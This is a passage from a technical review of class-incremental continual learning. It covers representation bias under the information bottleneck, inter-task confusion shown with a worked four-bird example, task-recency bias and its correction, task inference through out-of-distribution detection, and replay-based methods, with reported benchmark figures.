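$$I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).$$

A sufficient representation $Z$ is minimal if it has the smallest $I(X;Z)$ of all sufficient representations. It keeps what the label depends on and as little else about the input as possible.

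Song and colleagues take over an idea from the information bottleneck theory of Naftali Tishby and others, according to which training moves a network towards such a representation by minimising

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much information about the label is worth. In task $i$, the network would then learn a $Z_i$ that is sufficient for the labels $Y_i$ of that task and otherwise retains as little as possible about the inputs $X_i$. Information that would separate a class in task 1 from a class in task 2 does not help to predict $Y_1$, and it does not help to predict $Y_2$ either. Neither task gives the network a reason to keep it. When the network finally has to choose among all classes, the combined representation may therefore have

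$$I(Z;Y) < I(X;Y).$$

They call this representation bias.

Telling cardinals from jays in the first task takes 1 bit, and a feature that records only whether the bird is red provides it. That feature is sufficient, and it is minimal because no sufficient representation could contain less information. It is also minimal and sufficient for telling tanagers from goldfinches. Telling all four species apart takes 2 bits, which the photographs contain, but the feature still provides only 1. It cannot separate cardinals from tanagers, which are both red, or jays from goldfinches, neither of which is red.

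But minimality allows this outcome without requiring it. Every bird in the first task has a crest, so a crest detector would give the same output for all of them and add nothing to $I(X_1;Z_1)$. A representation could include it and still be minimal. Minimality rules out only features that vary among birds of the same species, such as exact bill length. The argument in *InfoCL* thus shows that a network may lose features that later classes require, but experiments are needed to determine whether real networks do.

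### Measurements on text

Song and colleagues used two collections of sentences. In FewRel, the network has to name the relation, such as "director" or "screenwriter", between two things a sentence mentions. In MAVEN, it has to name a type of event. The researchers divided FewRel's 80 relations and MAVEN's 120 event types into ten tasks each. They compared joint training with three replay methods that stored ten sentences per class.

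They estimated $I(X_1;Z_1)$ right after the first task, before later training could damage the representation, and $I(Z;Y)$ over all classes at the end of training. The last row of the table gives the results for InfoCL, their own remedy.

| Training | FewRel, $I(X_1;Z_1)$ | FewRel, $I(Z;Y)$ | MAVEN, $I(X_1;Z_1)$ | MAVEN, $I(Z;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 2.42 | 2.45 | 3.50 | 2.42 |
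| RP-CRE | 2.08 | 2.21 | 3.15 | 2.31 |
| CRL | 2.12 | 2.18 | 3.12 | 2.30 |
| CRECL | 2.20 | 2.31 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| InfoCL | 2.32 | 2.38 | 3.20 | 2.37 |

Networks trained in sequence score lower than the jointly trained network in every column, as the theory predicts. But the comparison can't show whether they discarded the missing information or never learned it, because after the first task they had seen 8 relations, while the jointly trained network had seen all 80.

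The values are also too low to be correct. InfoCL names the right relation 85.4 per cent of the time. If the 80 relations are equally common, a network that accurate must have at least 3.3 nats of information about them (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the estimate is 2.38. The researchers used MINE, which trains a second network to find a lower limit on the mutual information. Here the limit is evidently far below the true value, so the table can at best rank the methods.

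### Do networks discard what they do not need?

The theory behind these measurements assumes that training removes unnecessary information. The best-known evidence came from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), who tracked mutual information while training small networks. Information about the input rose at first, then fell during a long second phase. They suggested that this compression explains why deep networks do well on new data.

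Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got the same result. They then replaced the network's tanh activation function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, with ReLU, which has no upper limit. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training.

The difference came from how the experiment measured information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins to get a finite number. As the weights grow, a tanh unit's output moves to one end of its range or the other, so nearly all inputs land in the two outermost bins and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread out further as the weights grow. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input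 and a unit's output is generally infinite for both kinds of unit.

The strict definition also gives absurd results for text, but for a different reason. A network that gives every sentence a slightly different representation keeps all the information about its input, including whatever will separate future classes, so the quantity that training supposedly reduces stays constant. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as constant or infinite in all deterministic networks. By this standard, the jointly trained network and the sequential ones in the table would probably score the same and be sufficient for every class. The differences measured with MINE more likely reflect how easily another network can extract the information from the features.

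That is arguably the more relevant quantity, because a classifier's final layer is linear and can use only linearly decodable information. A faint trace of the crest in the features doesn't help it separate cardinals from tanagers.

One part of the compression idea held up. Saxe and colleagues trained a deep linear network on a task with 100 inputs, of which 70 had no effect on the correct output. Information about those 70 inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the input as a whole kept increasing. So networks can lose information that is irrelevant to a task even if they don't compress the input as a whole.

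However, the 70 inputs were pure noise for the task, whereas a cardinal's bill is merely redundant, because it separates cardinals from jays as well as colour does. If a network fails to learn the bill, the more likely reason is that learning colour has already used up most of the training signal.

Later work has not settled the general dispute. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the experiments and found evidence on both sides. The apparent loss of information was often geometric, meaning that the representations moved closer together. Similarly, *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) links the second phase to a shrinking spread of representations within each class.

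Tight clusters and low information need not go together. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, trained about 500 models with noise built in, so that mutual information was finite. The relation between clustering and mutual information was nonlinear, and it reversed under some training settings. They also mention reversible networks, whose inputs can be reconstructed from their features. These networks have little capacity to form tight clusters but classify new images very well, so a network need not discard information to generalise well.

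*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids infinite values by using units with discrete outputs, and still calls the two phases a matter of "ongoing debate".

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output. They studied nine image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of them, the decoder could reconstruct nearly all of the variation in the first layer's input, but only 10 to 40 per cent in the last layer compared. But the loss depended mainly on how narrow a layer was relative to its input. When the researchers compared the trained layers with random ones of the same shape, the effect of training differed between architectures.

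Networks thus do not always discard what the current task does not require. The argument for local cues needs only the weaker claim that training on one task does little to make an attribute easy to read from the network's features if the task doesn't reward it. *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) gives the example of rabbits and whales, which a network can tell apart by the colours of the animal and the background. Separating the two classes this way doesn't require many of a rabbit's other attributes.

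### Learning more than the task requires

Nobody knows which attributes later classes will require, so an obvious remedy is to make the network learn more of them than its current task needs. Guo, Liu and Zhao (2022), in *Online Continual Learning through Mutual Information Maximization*, argue for this with the example of a network trained to tell black dogs from white cats. Two features, one for black and one for white, are enough to minimise the loss. If chickens and pigs of many colours come next, those two features are not enough, and the network has to change its feature extractor, which damages what it had learned about cats and dogs. On this account, missing features cause forgetting as well as confusion between classes.

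OCM is a method for online learning, in which the network sees each small batch of new data only once. It combines the usual classification loss, computed on a memory of stored images, with a term that maximises the information that the features carry about the input. A further term keeps the features of stored images close to what they were before the current task.

Computing the information about the input is impractical, so OCM maximises a lower bound on it. For each of the $B$ images in a batch, the method makes an altered copy $x_i'$ by cropping, flipping or removing colour. If $F(x)$ is a compact version of the features and $g(x_i,x_j') = e^{F(x_i)\cdot F(x_j')/r}$ measures how similar two images are to the network, with $r$ a constant, then

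$$I(X;F(X)) \ge \log B + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{g(x_i,x_i')}{\sum_{j} g(x_i,x_j')}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network picks the right copy out of the batch. If the batch contains several black dogs, color alone can't identify the right copy, so the network has to represent other features of each dog. The bound can't exceed $\log B$, so larger batches let it measure more information. The researchers enlarged their batches by turning every image into 16 rotated versions.

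CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the classes split into five tasks of two and 1,000 images stored, OCM reached 77.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.1 for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, with 5,000 stored images, OCM reached 42.4 per cent and the best earlier method 36.5. Without the term for information about the input, OCM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.9 per cent, so the gain depends on that term.

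But two further tests complicate the explanation. When the researchers removed random cropping, accuracy fell to 58.4 per cent, about as low as without the whole term, so what the network learns evidently depends on how they alter the copies. The full term also draws together images of the same class. When they left that part out, accuracy was 60.8 per cent, so retaining more detail about each image did little by itself.

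Guo and colleagues concede that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to define the full set of features of a class. They roughly measure completeness by counting the directions in which the features vary substantially, and OCM's features do so in more directions than those of the methods they compared it with. This doesn't show that the extra directions are useful for later classes.

InfoCL applies a similar objective to text. While the network learns a task, InfoCL keeps a slow copy of it, whose weights move about 1 per cent of the way towards the current weights at each step. The objective draws the network's representation of a sentence towards the slow copy's representations of sentences from the same class. The reasoning is that early representations contain more information about the input, which the network can recover from the slow copy before it is lost. This relies on the compression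 phase that Saxe and colleagues did not find in ReLU networks. Without that phase, the slow copy has no extra information, although the objective might still help for other reasons.

InfoCL's gains are modest. It scored 85.4 per cent on FewRel, compared with 84.7 for the best earlier method, and 75.3 on MAVEN, compared with 73.7. On TACRED, another set of relations, it was slightly worse than the best. Removing the comparison with the slow copy lowered the score by 0.5 to 0.7 points on the four data sets. If the method works by separating similar classes, it should help most with the classes that are easiest to confuse. On FewRel, its lead over CRL grew from 2.3 points overall to 3.3 on the most confusable fifth of the classes, but on MAVEN the lead stayed about the same.

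The researchers also looked at "director" and "screenwriter", which came in different tasks. Both InfoCL and CRL classified every "director" sentence correctly after learning that class. When "screenwriter" arrived, CRL's accuracy dropped sharply, while InfoCL's remained fairly stable. InfoCL's representations of the two classes were already partly separate before it trained on "screenwriter". This is the desired behaviour, but the evidence is a single pair that the researchers selected.

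### Which extra information helps

A network that keeps as much information as possible about its input also keeps the noise. Camera angle, for example, is information about a photograph, but it won't help identify any bird. In the companion paper *RepCL*, the same team (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to plain information maximisation and proposes keeping what examples of the same class have in common. They argue that any shared attribute might separate the class from a later one, while differences within a class are mostly useless for that purpose.

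The quantity to maximise is then $I(Z;Z^+)$, the mutual information between the representations of two examples of the same class. RepCL uses two objectives to increase it. The first is a contrastive objective, which draws sentences of the same class together and pushes other classes away. The second hides some words of a sentence and trains the network to fill them in with the help of the representation of another sentence from the same class.

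To compare the two kinds of information, the researchers started from FEA, a plain replay method with the same training stages, and added either a term for information about the input or the RepCL objectives. These are the results on FewRel:

| | FEA | FEA with input information | RepCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the input, $I(X_1;Z_1)$ | 2.35 | 2.44 | 2.41 |
| Information shared within the class, $I(Z_1;Z_1^+)$ | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
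| Final accuracy (per cent) | 84.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

The network with the most information about its input was not the most accurate, which supports the objection. The evidence for the alternative is weaker, since it consists of a difference of 0.02 in an estimate that the researchers describe as unstable. FEA also had slightly more information about the input than InfoCL, at 2.35 against 2.32, and was a point less accurate. The accuracies are somewhat uncertain too, because the two papers report different results for RP-CRE on MAVEN, 73.6 and 74.8. That gap is nearly as large as most of the improvements being compared.

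White birds against a blue sky share their wings and much of their outline with airplanes. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Constructing Enhanced Mutual Information for Online Class-Incremental Learning* that forcing the two classes apart without regard for such similarities may damage what the network knew about birds and also leave it confused about airplanes. Their method therefore has separate objectives for learning varied features, finding what is typical of each class and keeping classes apart.

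All of these objectives are limited to the data of the current task and whatever is in memory. If the first task contains only cardinals and jays, every bird has a crest, so a contrastive objective does not reward detecting one. The *RepCL* paper acknowledges this limit and gives it as the reason for the objective with missing words. Removing that objective lowered the score on FewRel by 0.8 points, and removing the contrastive one lowered it by 0.3. For birds, the equivalent would be to cover part of a photograph of one cardinal and reconstruct it with the help of a photograph of another, which rewards learning what cardinals look like, including the features they share with jays.

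Guo and colleagues note that pretraining on many classes is another way to obtain fuller representations. A network that has already learned hundreds of bird species, for example, can probably detect crests. But the classifier on top must also use those features. In Lesort's tests with frozen pretrained networks, classifiers that learned one task at a time still relied on features that worked only within the task.

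## How a shared cue becomes a wrong label

A classifier can have a feature for the crest and still label a cardinal as a tanager. An example with four species and two cues is enough to trace this error from the first weight update to the wrong label.

### Four birds and two cues

The first task is to tell male cardinals, which are red, from blue jays. Both have crests. The second is to tell male scarlet tanagers, which are red, from male indigo buntings, which are blue. Neither has a crest. (Scarlet tanagers also have black wings, which this example ignores.) Suppose the network has one feature for colour, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and another for the crest, +1 if present and −1 if absent. A cardinal is then (1, 1), a jay (−1, 1), a tanager (1, −1) and a bunting (−1, −1). No two species have the same features, so a linear layer could tell all four apart.

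All the weights of that layer start at zero, and in each task the loss compares only that task's two classes, so both classes start with a probability of 0.5. A photograph of a cardinal raises the cardinal's weights on colour and crest by 0.5 times the learning rate each. A photograph of a jay changes these weights by the same amount, but in the direction that lowers the cardinal's score. The colour weight rises again because the jay's colour is −1. The crest weight falls because the jay's crest is +1, which cancels the increase from the cardinal. If the task has as many jays as cardinals, the errors on the two birds stay equal in size, so the crest weight stays at zero. The same happens with the tanagers and buntings.

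Suppose the colour weights end at 2 and −2 for the first pair and at 3 and −3 for the second. The second task will reach these larger weights if it trains for about seven times as many steps. A photograph of a cardinal then gets the following scores, shown beside those from a jointly trained layer with weights of size 2 on both cues:

| Class | Weights (colour, crest), in sequence | Score | Probability | Weights, joint training | Score | Probability |
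|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.27 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Blue jay | −2, 0 | −2 | 0.005 | −2, 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Scarlet tanager | 3, 0 | 3 | 0.73 | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Indigo bunting | −3, 0 | −3 | 0.002 | −2, −2 | −4 | 0.0003 |

The network trained in sequence has solved each task perfectly. When shown a cardinal and limited to the names "cardinal" and "jay", it picks "cardinal" with a probability of 0.98. When all four names are available, it labels every cardinal as a tanager and every jay as a bunting, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. The weights for cardinals and jays have not changed since the first task, so the network has not forgotten those classes. In joint training, the crest weights grow as fast as the colour weights from the first step, because the crest separates classes that appear together.

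The result depends on which classes the loss covers. If the second task's loss also covered cardinals and jays, every photograph of a tanager would lower the cardinal's score through all of the tanager's features, including the missing crest. The crest weights would then change, and the network might label cardinals correctly. But this works only because the example supplies a crest feature, which a real network might not have learned. In their survey *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared the two losses on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, without stored images. Final accuracy was 7.9 per cent with the loss over all classes so far and 10.1 per cent with the loss over only the current task's classes.

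The same error can occur with photographs of real birds. Zhang and colleagues found that DER confused similar species from successive tasks of CUB-200, a bird image dataset.

### Confusion and forgetting

Masana and colleagues point out that inter-task confusion can affect every layer of a network, because no layer trains on classes from different tasks together. The missing crest weight is the mildest case, since it affects only the last layer. In a worse case, the earlier layers never learn to detect crests.

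The survey lists inter-task confusion among the causes of catastrophic forgetting. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, object that a network cannot forget a distinction it never learned. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (2025) likewise criticizes earlier work for mixing up the two problems.

Khademi Nori and Kim separate forgetting from confusion by splitting the loss of a classifier with $N$ classes into the losses of $N(N-1)/2$ pairwise classifiers. Of the six pairs among the four birds, cardinal–jay and tanager–bunting lie within a task, and the other four lie across tasks. Sequential training without replay reduces only the losses of the pairs within a task. For 100 classes in ten equal tasks, that is 450 pairs out of 4,950. In this framework, forgetting is a rise in the loss on pairs that the network once separated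 well, and confusion comes from the pairs that training never optimized.

They prove that a network which minimises the within-task losses, and so forgets as little as possible, is still not optimal if those losses and the total loss have different minimisers. This conclusion follows almost directly from the condition. The theorem doesn't establish how often real tasks meet the condition, or how much the confusion reduces accuracy.

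They propose modelling each class separately. A generative classifier learns how probable each photograph is under each class, and picks the class that gives the highest probability. The model of cardinals then has to describe the crest, whether or not jays have one too, and training doesn't require comparing classes from different tasks. On CIFAR-100, such a classifier reached 49.5 per cent accuracy, against 54.1 for an ordinary classifier trained on all the tasks together. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 56.0 and 82.1 per cent. A perfect model of every class would solve the problem, but describing a class well enough is harder than separating it from a few others.

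One method from *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* keeps the ordinary classifier but reserves a separate region of feature space for each task. In the bird example, this would help only if the network used something other than colour to choose the region. Otherwise, it would place a cardinal's features among those of the tanagers.

### Which bird wins the tie

Colour does not distinguish a cardinal from a tanager. In the example, the network chooses "tanager" only because the second task ended with weights of size 3 and the first with weights of size 2. If these sizes were reversed, the network would label every tanager as a cardinal and every bunting as a jay, and its accuracy would still be 50 per cent.

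The network usually chooses the newer class. Masana and colleagues call this task-recency bias, a tendency to favour the classes learned last. It comes mainly from imbalanced data, because by the end of training the network has just seen many photographs of the new classes and few or none of the old ones. In a network trained with 2,000 stored images from CIFAR-100, Masana and colleagues found that the last layer had larger weights and constant terms for the most recent classes. These raise the scores of new classes for almost any photograph, whether or not it shares a cue with them.

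The two problems make each other worse. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, point out that similar classes have only a small margin between them, so a slight bias is enough to push many examples over the boundary. A new class is also more likely to resemble an old one as the number of classes grows.

In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), networks classify a sentence by generating its label. Most of the loss came from near-duplicate classes, where the networks gave sentences from an earlier class the label of a newer one, such as "city of death" instead of "city of residence". The loss arose at the first word where the two labels differ. The proposed remedy looks for such conflicts by checking whether the network's internal state at that word has come closer to an earlier class's stored average than that class's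 nearest neighbour is.

A shared cue can also lead a network to give a new example an old class's label. *Alleviating Regional Shortcuts for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn 60 classes from plentiful data, freeze their feature extractor and then learn 40 more from a few photographs of each. Most of the mistakes on new classes involved assigning an old class's label. In one case, the network labelled a photograph of corn as "ant" because it attended to an ant-like insect on the cob. It responded very little to the corn, even in the training photographs.

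They trace this to the first stage of training, when the network correctly identified most of the old classes using only small regions of each image. They also prove that training moves weight towards the most distinctive region. The proof assumes that moving weight there never helps a competing class, which is plausible within one task but fails when a later class shares the region. To fix this, they add a second set of features for patterns that many classes share, so that some part of the network responds to corn.

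### What bias correction can repair

Wu and colleagues' method, BiC, corrects the tilt with two numbers. It leaves the score $o_k$ of every old class alone and replaces the score of every new class with

$$q_k = \alpha\, o_k + \beta.$$

After ordinary training, BiC freezes the network and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small, balanced set of old and new images held out of training. On CIFAR-100, this set included one in ten of the stored images.

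Suppose that the sequential network had learned a little about crests, with a crest weight of 0.3 for cardinals and jays and −0.3 for tanagers and buntings. A photograph of a cardinal would get a score of 2.3 for "cardinal" and 2.7 for "tanager", so the tilt would outweigh the crest information and the label would still be wrong. The correction with $\alpha = 2/3$ and $\beta = 0$ lowers the "tanager" score to 1.8, which makes "cardinal" the label. A photograph of a tanager gets 1.7 for "cardinal" and 2.2 for "tanager" after the correction, so it keeps the right label.

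If the crest weights are exactly zero, no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ will help, because a cardinal and a tanager then get the same four scores. Any rule that uses only the scores must give both birds the same label, so reducing the tanager's advantage would move the errors from the cardinals to the tanagers. Retraining the last layer on all four species would solve the problem, because the crest is still among the features. If the crest were missing from the features, the earlier layers would have to learn it.

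Wu and colleagues measured how much the first two repairs improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, using five steps of 20 classes and 2,000 stored images. Accuracy after the last step was 40.3 per cent without correction and 56.7 per cent with BiC. Retraining the last layer on all the data, including the old images that the method is not supposed to have, raised it to 60.9 per cent. Joint training of the whole network gave higher accuracy still, and they attribute the remaining gap to bias in the feature layers.

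In this experiment, a two-parameter correction recovered about four fifths of the accuracy that a new last layer could recover. This is strong evidence that the bias toward new classes was large, and a reason not to blame missing features for every old image that gets a new label. The correction did not recover everything, however. On ImageNet, BiC ended 10.5 points below joint training with 100 classes and 16.0 points below it with 1,000.

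Bias correction helps less when there are no stored images to train on. In Khademi Nori and Kim's comparison, the best bias-correcting method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 8.0 to 23.4 per cent, while joint training reached 54.1 per cent. They argue that a few correction parameters cannot make up for thousands of pairs of classes that the network never learned to separate.

### First the task, then the class

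Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, locate the error by splitting each probability into two factors. If every image belongs to one class and every class to one task, the probability of class $j$ in task $k$ is

$$P(k,j \mid x) = P(k \mid x)\; P(j \mid k, x),$$

the probability of the task times the probability of the class within the task.

For the photograph of a cardinal, the probabilities of "cardinal" and "jay" add up to 0.27, which is the probability of task 1. Within task 1, the probability of "cardinal" is 0.98. Multiplying the two gives the 0.27 in the table. Nearly all of the error comes from the low probability of task 1.

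Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the loss for inferring the task is at most $\delta$ and the loss for choosing a class within it is at most $\epsilon$, then the loss for the full problem is at most

$$\epsilon + \delta.$$

For the cardinal, the task loss of 1.30 and the class loss of 0.02 add up to 1.32. The theory also shows, conversely, that a network with a full loss of at most $\eta$ has a loss of at most $\eta$ on each part. A method that only prevents forgetting keeps $\epsilon$ small but puts no limit on $\delta$.

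The network trains on each task without images from later ones. Kim and colleagues therefore connect task inference with out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. If each task has a reliable detector that estimates the probability that an image belongs to that task, the network can compare the detectors' outputs to choose a task. Conversely, a network that can infer the task can serve as a detector for each one.

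The guarantee for a task chosen by comparing detectors weakens as the number of tasks grows. If detector $k$ has a loss of at most $\delta_k$ and the image belongs to task $k_0$, dividing each detector's output by their sum gives a task loss of at most

$$e^{\delta_{k_0}} \sum_k \left(1-e^{-\delta_k}\right).$$

With ten tasks and a loss of 0.05 per detector, each detector gives the right answer a probability of about 0.95. The bound on the task loss is then 0.51, which guarantees only that the right task gets a probability of at least 0.60. Each new task adds another detector that might wrongly classify the image as belonging to its task.

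Such a detector can fail if it learns only a partial cue. For task 2, a detector that uses only colour has learned that its birds are red or blue, so a cardinal, which is red, looks like a member of the task. This can happen even though colour is a real attribute of the tanager and fully separates it from the bunting. Kim and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that cross-entropy training captures only a subset of the features, and that the missing features may be the ones that separate outsiders from the task. They suggest learning as many features as possible from each task, which is also the idea behind OCM.

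### Better detectors, fewer wrong tasks

To test the theory, the researchers used HAT and SupSup, two methods that reserve parts of a network for each task, which almost eliminates forgetting. They combined each with CSI, a detection method that treats rotated copies of the training images as outsiders. Colour does not distinguish an upright cardinal from a rotated one, so this training should encourage the network to use other features, such as shape.

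The results below are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with no stored images. The last column is the accuracy without the task identity divided by the accuracy with it. This is the share of images classified correctly within their own task that are also classified correctly among all 100 classes.

| Method | Task given | Task not given | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
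| HAT | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49 |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0 | 63.3 | 69 |
| SupSup | 87.9 | 44.6 | 51 |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0 | 65.1 | 70 |

Of the images that the network could classify correctly within their task, it assigned half to a class from another task without CSI and about three in ten with it. Most of the improvement came from choosing between tasks, but accuracy within each task also rose, so detection does not account for the whole gain. CSI also changes the training in several ways at once. Both combinations beat Dark Experience Replay, the best replay method in the comparison, which reached 53.7 per cent with 2,000 stored images.

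A second test changed only the outputs of networks that had finished training. The researchers applied ODIN, which rescales the scores and slightly alters the input, to nine methods. Detection and accuracy both improved in four of them. Detection got worse in the other five, and accuracy fell in all of those except Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. LwF's accuracy rose from 45.3 to 51.8 per cent, although its detection got slightly worse. Kim and colleagues explain that LwF had a severe tilt towards later tasks and that ODIN's rescaling works much like BiC's correction. Reducing the tilt can therefore improve labels even when the network gets no better at recognising outsiders.

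These experiments also contradict Khademi Nori and Kim's hypothesis that a method which prevents forgetting but does nothing about confusion can reach at most $100/T$ per cent accuracy with $T$ tasks. Accuracy on the birds equals this limit, at 50 per cent with two tasks. For CIFAR-10 in five tasks the limit would be 20 per cent, but plain HAT reached 62.7 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments without storing any images. Real networks evidently learn some features that separate classes across tasks, even though no task requires them to.

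Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that an ordinary detector is not the best tool for inferring the task because it must handle any outsider. In continual learning, the alternatives are the other tasks, and replay provides samples from them. The paper's method therefore compares how likely an image is under one task with how likely it is under the alternatives. For a cardinal, this means judging whether it looks more like the birds of task 1 than those of task 2, and a stored cardinal shows that the crest is relevant to that judgment.

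Pretraining does not remove the problem. *MoTE* (2025) adds a small trainable module to a pretrained network for each task. In plots of the resulting features, each module separated its own classes well but mixed up some images from other tasks. Combining the modules reduced the overlap. These plots help illustrate the problem, but they can distort distances, so they are a less reliable way to measure it.

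### A causal account

In *CafeBoost* (2023), Qiu, Li and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why class-incremental learning suffers more from this problem than the other two settings. In their example, a network trained on grey elephants and orange leopards can separate them by colour alone, without learning their coat patterns. They call the result task-induced bias, and also use the term for the network's tendency to favour new classes.

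The diagram has three variables: the image $X$, the label $Y$ and the task $T$. The task influences which images appear and which labels are possible, so besides the direct path from $X$ to $Y$ there is a second one,

$$X \leftarrow T \rightarrow Y.$$

It is like the correlation between carrying a lighter and getting lung cancer. Smoking leads to both, but lighters do not cause cancer.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity, which blocks the second path just as comparing smokers only with other smokers blocks a path through smoking. In domain-incremental learning, every task has the same labels in the same proportions, so there is no arrow from $T$ to $Y$. In class-incremental learning, the task determines which labels are possible, but the network doesn't receive the task's identity at test time, so the path stays open.

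This explains well why telling the network which task it faces corrects its errors on cardinals. The explanation for domain-incremental learning is weaker. In Lesort's sequence, blue cars and yellow bikes are followed by yellow cars and blue bikes. The labels are the same in both tasks, yet colour still misleads the network, because removing the arrow from task to label does not stop the relation between colour and label from changing between tasks.

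To close the path in class-incremental learning, Qiu and colleagues replace the usual prediction, $\sum_t P(Y \mid X,t)\,P(t \mid X)$, with

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_t P(Y \mid X,t)\,P(t),$$

where $do(X)$ stands for setting the image by intervention. The weight of each task no longer depends on the image.

Taken literally, that formula would still mislabel the cardinal as a tanager. With two equally common tasks, "cardinal" gets half of 0.98 and "tanager" gets half of 0.998, so the tanager wins by 0.50 to 0.49. The formula removes most of the bias toward "tanager", but it also discards $P(t \mid X)$, which Kim and colleagues show a good classifier must get right. If the network did use the crest to infer the task, the formula would ignore that information.

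The researchers built a less drastic module, which keeps a dictionary of each class's average features and uses attention to mix the relevant entries into the features of each new image. A leopard's representation can thus include features from classes in earlier tasks, possibly one whose coat pattern mattered. The gains are therefore evidence that the module works, but only indirect evidence for the causal theory.

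Those gains were large when the first task had many classes. On CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first task and the rest added in five steps, the module raised the accuracy of an existing method, LUCIR, from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent, averaged over the steps. With 25 steps, accuracy rose from 50.3 to 62.4 per cent. But when the first task had only 10 classes and each later task added 10 more, accuracy fell from 59.1 to 55.9 per cent. With 20 classes in the first task, the module raised accuracy by 2.4 points. The module recombines old features, and Qiu and colleagues explain that ten classes do not supply enough characteristics for later classes to share.

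### Replay and the boundary between tasks

Replay addresses the confusion more directly because it puts cardinals and tanagers in the same batch. Suppose the sequential network now trains on one photograph of each of the four birds, with a loss that covers all four classes. The cardinal's crest weight changes by 1.0 times the learning rate, and its colour weight by only 0.48 times. The crest, which neither task rewarded, immediately becomes the more useful cue.

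Replay is less balanced in practice. Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023) argue in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* that accuracy would be poor "even if there is no" forgetting, and that a network only partly learns the boundary between old and new classes from a small memory.

Their analysis starts from the fact that each photograph pushes its own class's score up and all other scores down. Suppose each batch has 10 new images and 10 stored ones. In the last of ten tasks on CIFAR-100, each of the 10 new classes then has about one photograph per batch, while the 90 old classes share 10. An old class gets an upward push only about once every nine batches, but every photograph of another class pushes it down. In the experiments, the downward pushes on old classes outweighed the upward ones by more as tasks accumulated, and accuracy on those classes fell as this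 gap widened.

Giving every class the same number of photographs does not fully remove the recency bias. The network has trained on the stored images many times and already assigns their correct labels probabilities close to 1, so further training on them barely lowers the new classes' scores. The new images are harder and produce larger errors, so training on them raises the new classes' scores by more than the stored images lower them.

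Guo and colleagues' method, GSA, splits the loss. For a stored image of an old class $c$, with $O$ the set of old classes and $N$ the set of new ones, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j\in O} e^{s_j}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+\sum_{j\in N} e^{s_j}}.$$

The first term compares the class with other old classes, and the second compares it with the new ones. For the cardinal in the example, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 1.32. The method computes the second term on batches with equal numbers of examples from every class, and it gives each class a weight that counteracts the imbalance in its past gradients.

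With 1,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, GSA reached 31.4 per cent accuracy, against 26.5 for the best of 16 other methods. With 5,000 it reached 49.7, against 42.5. It is less clear whether the gain comes from learning cross-task boundaries. When the researchers removed the term that compares old classes with new ones, accuracy with 1,000 images fell only to 29.9 per cent. Removing the term that compares old classes with one another lowered it to 12.7. But after the first few tasks, most pairs of old classes also come from different tasks, so this second term helps the network learn cross-task boundaries as well as retain old classes, and the test cannot separate the two effects.

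GSA balances the gradients to help the network use its features, and OCM is meant to increase the number of features it learns. Combining the two raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 53.7 per cent with 5,000 stored images, 4.0 points above GSA alone. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, the combination reached 77.5 per cent, only 0.3 points above the figure reported earlier for OCM alone.

Stored images can also help without retraining the network on their labels. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, penalise changes in the network's outputs on a few images from earlier tasks. When the bird network learns tanagers by colour alone, a stored cardinal's tanager score also rises from 0 to 3, which the penalty discourages. Weights of 1.5 on colour and −1.5 on the crest would still give a tanager a score of 3 but keep the cardinal's at 0. The penalty therefore encourages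 the network to use the crest, even though no bird in the second task has one.

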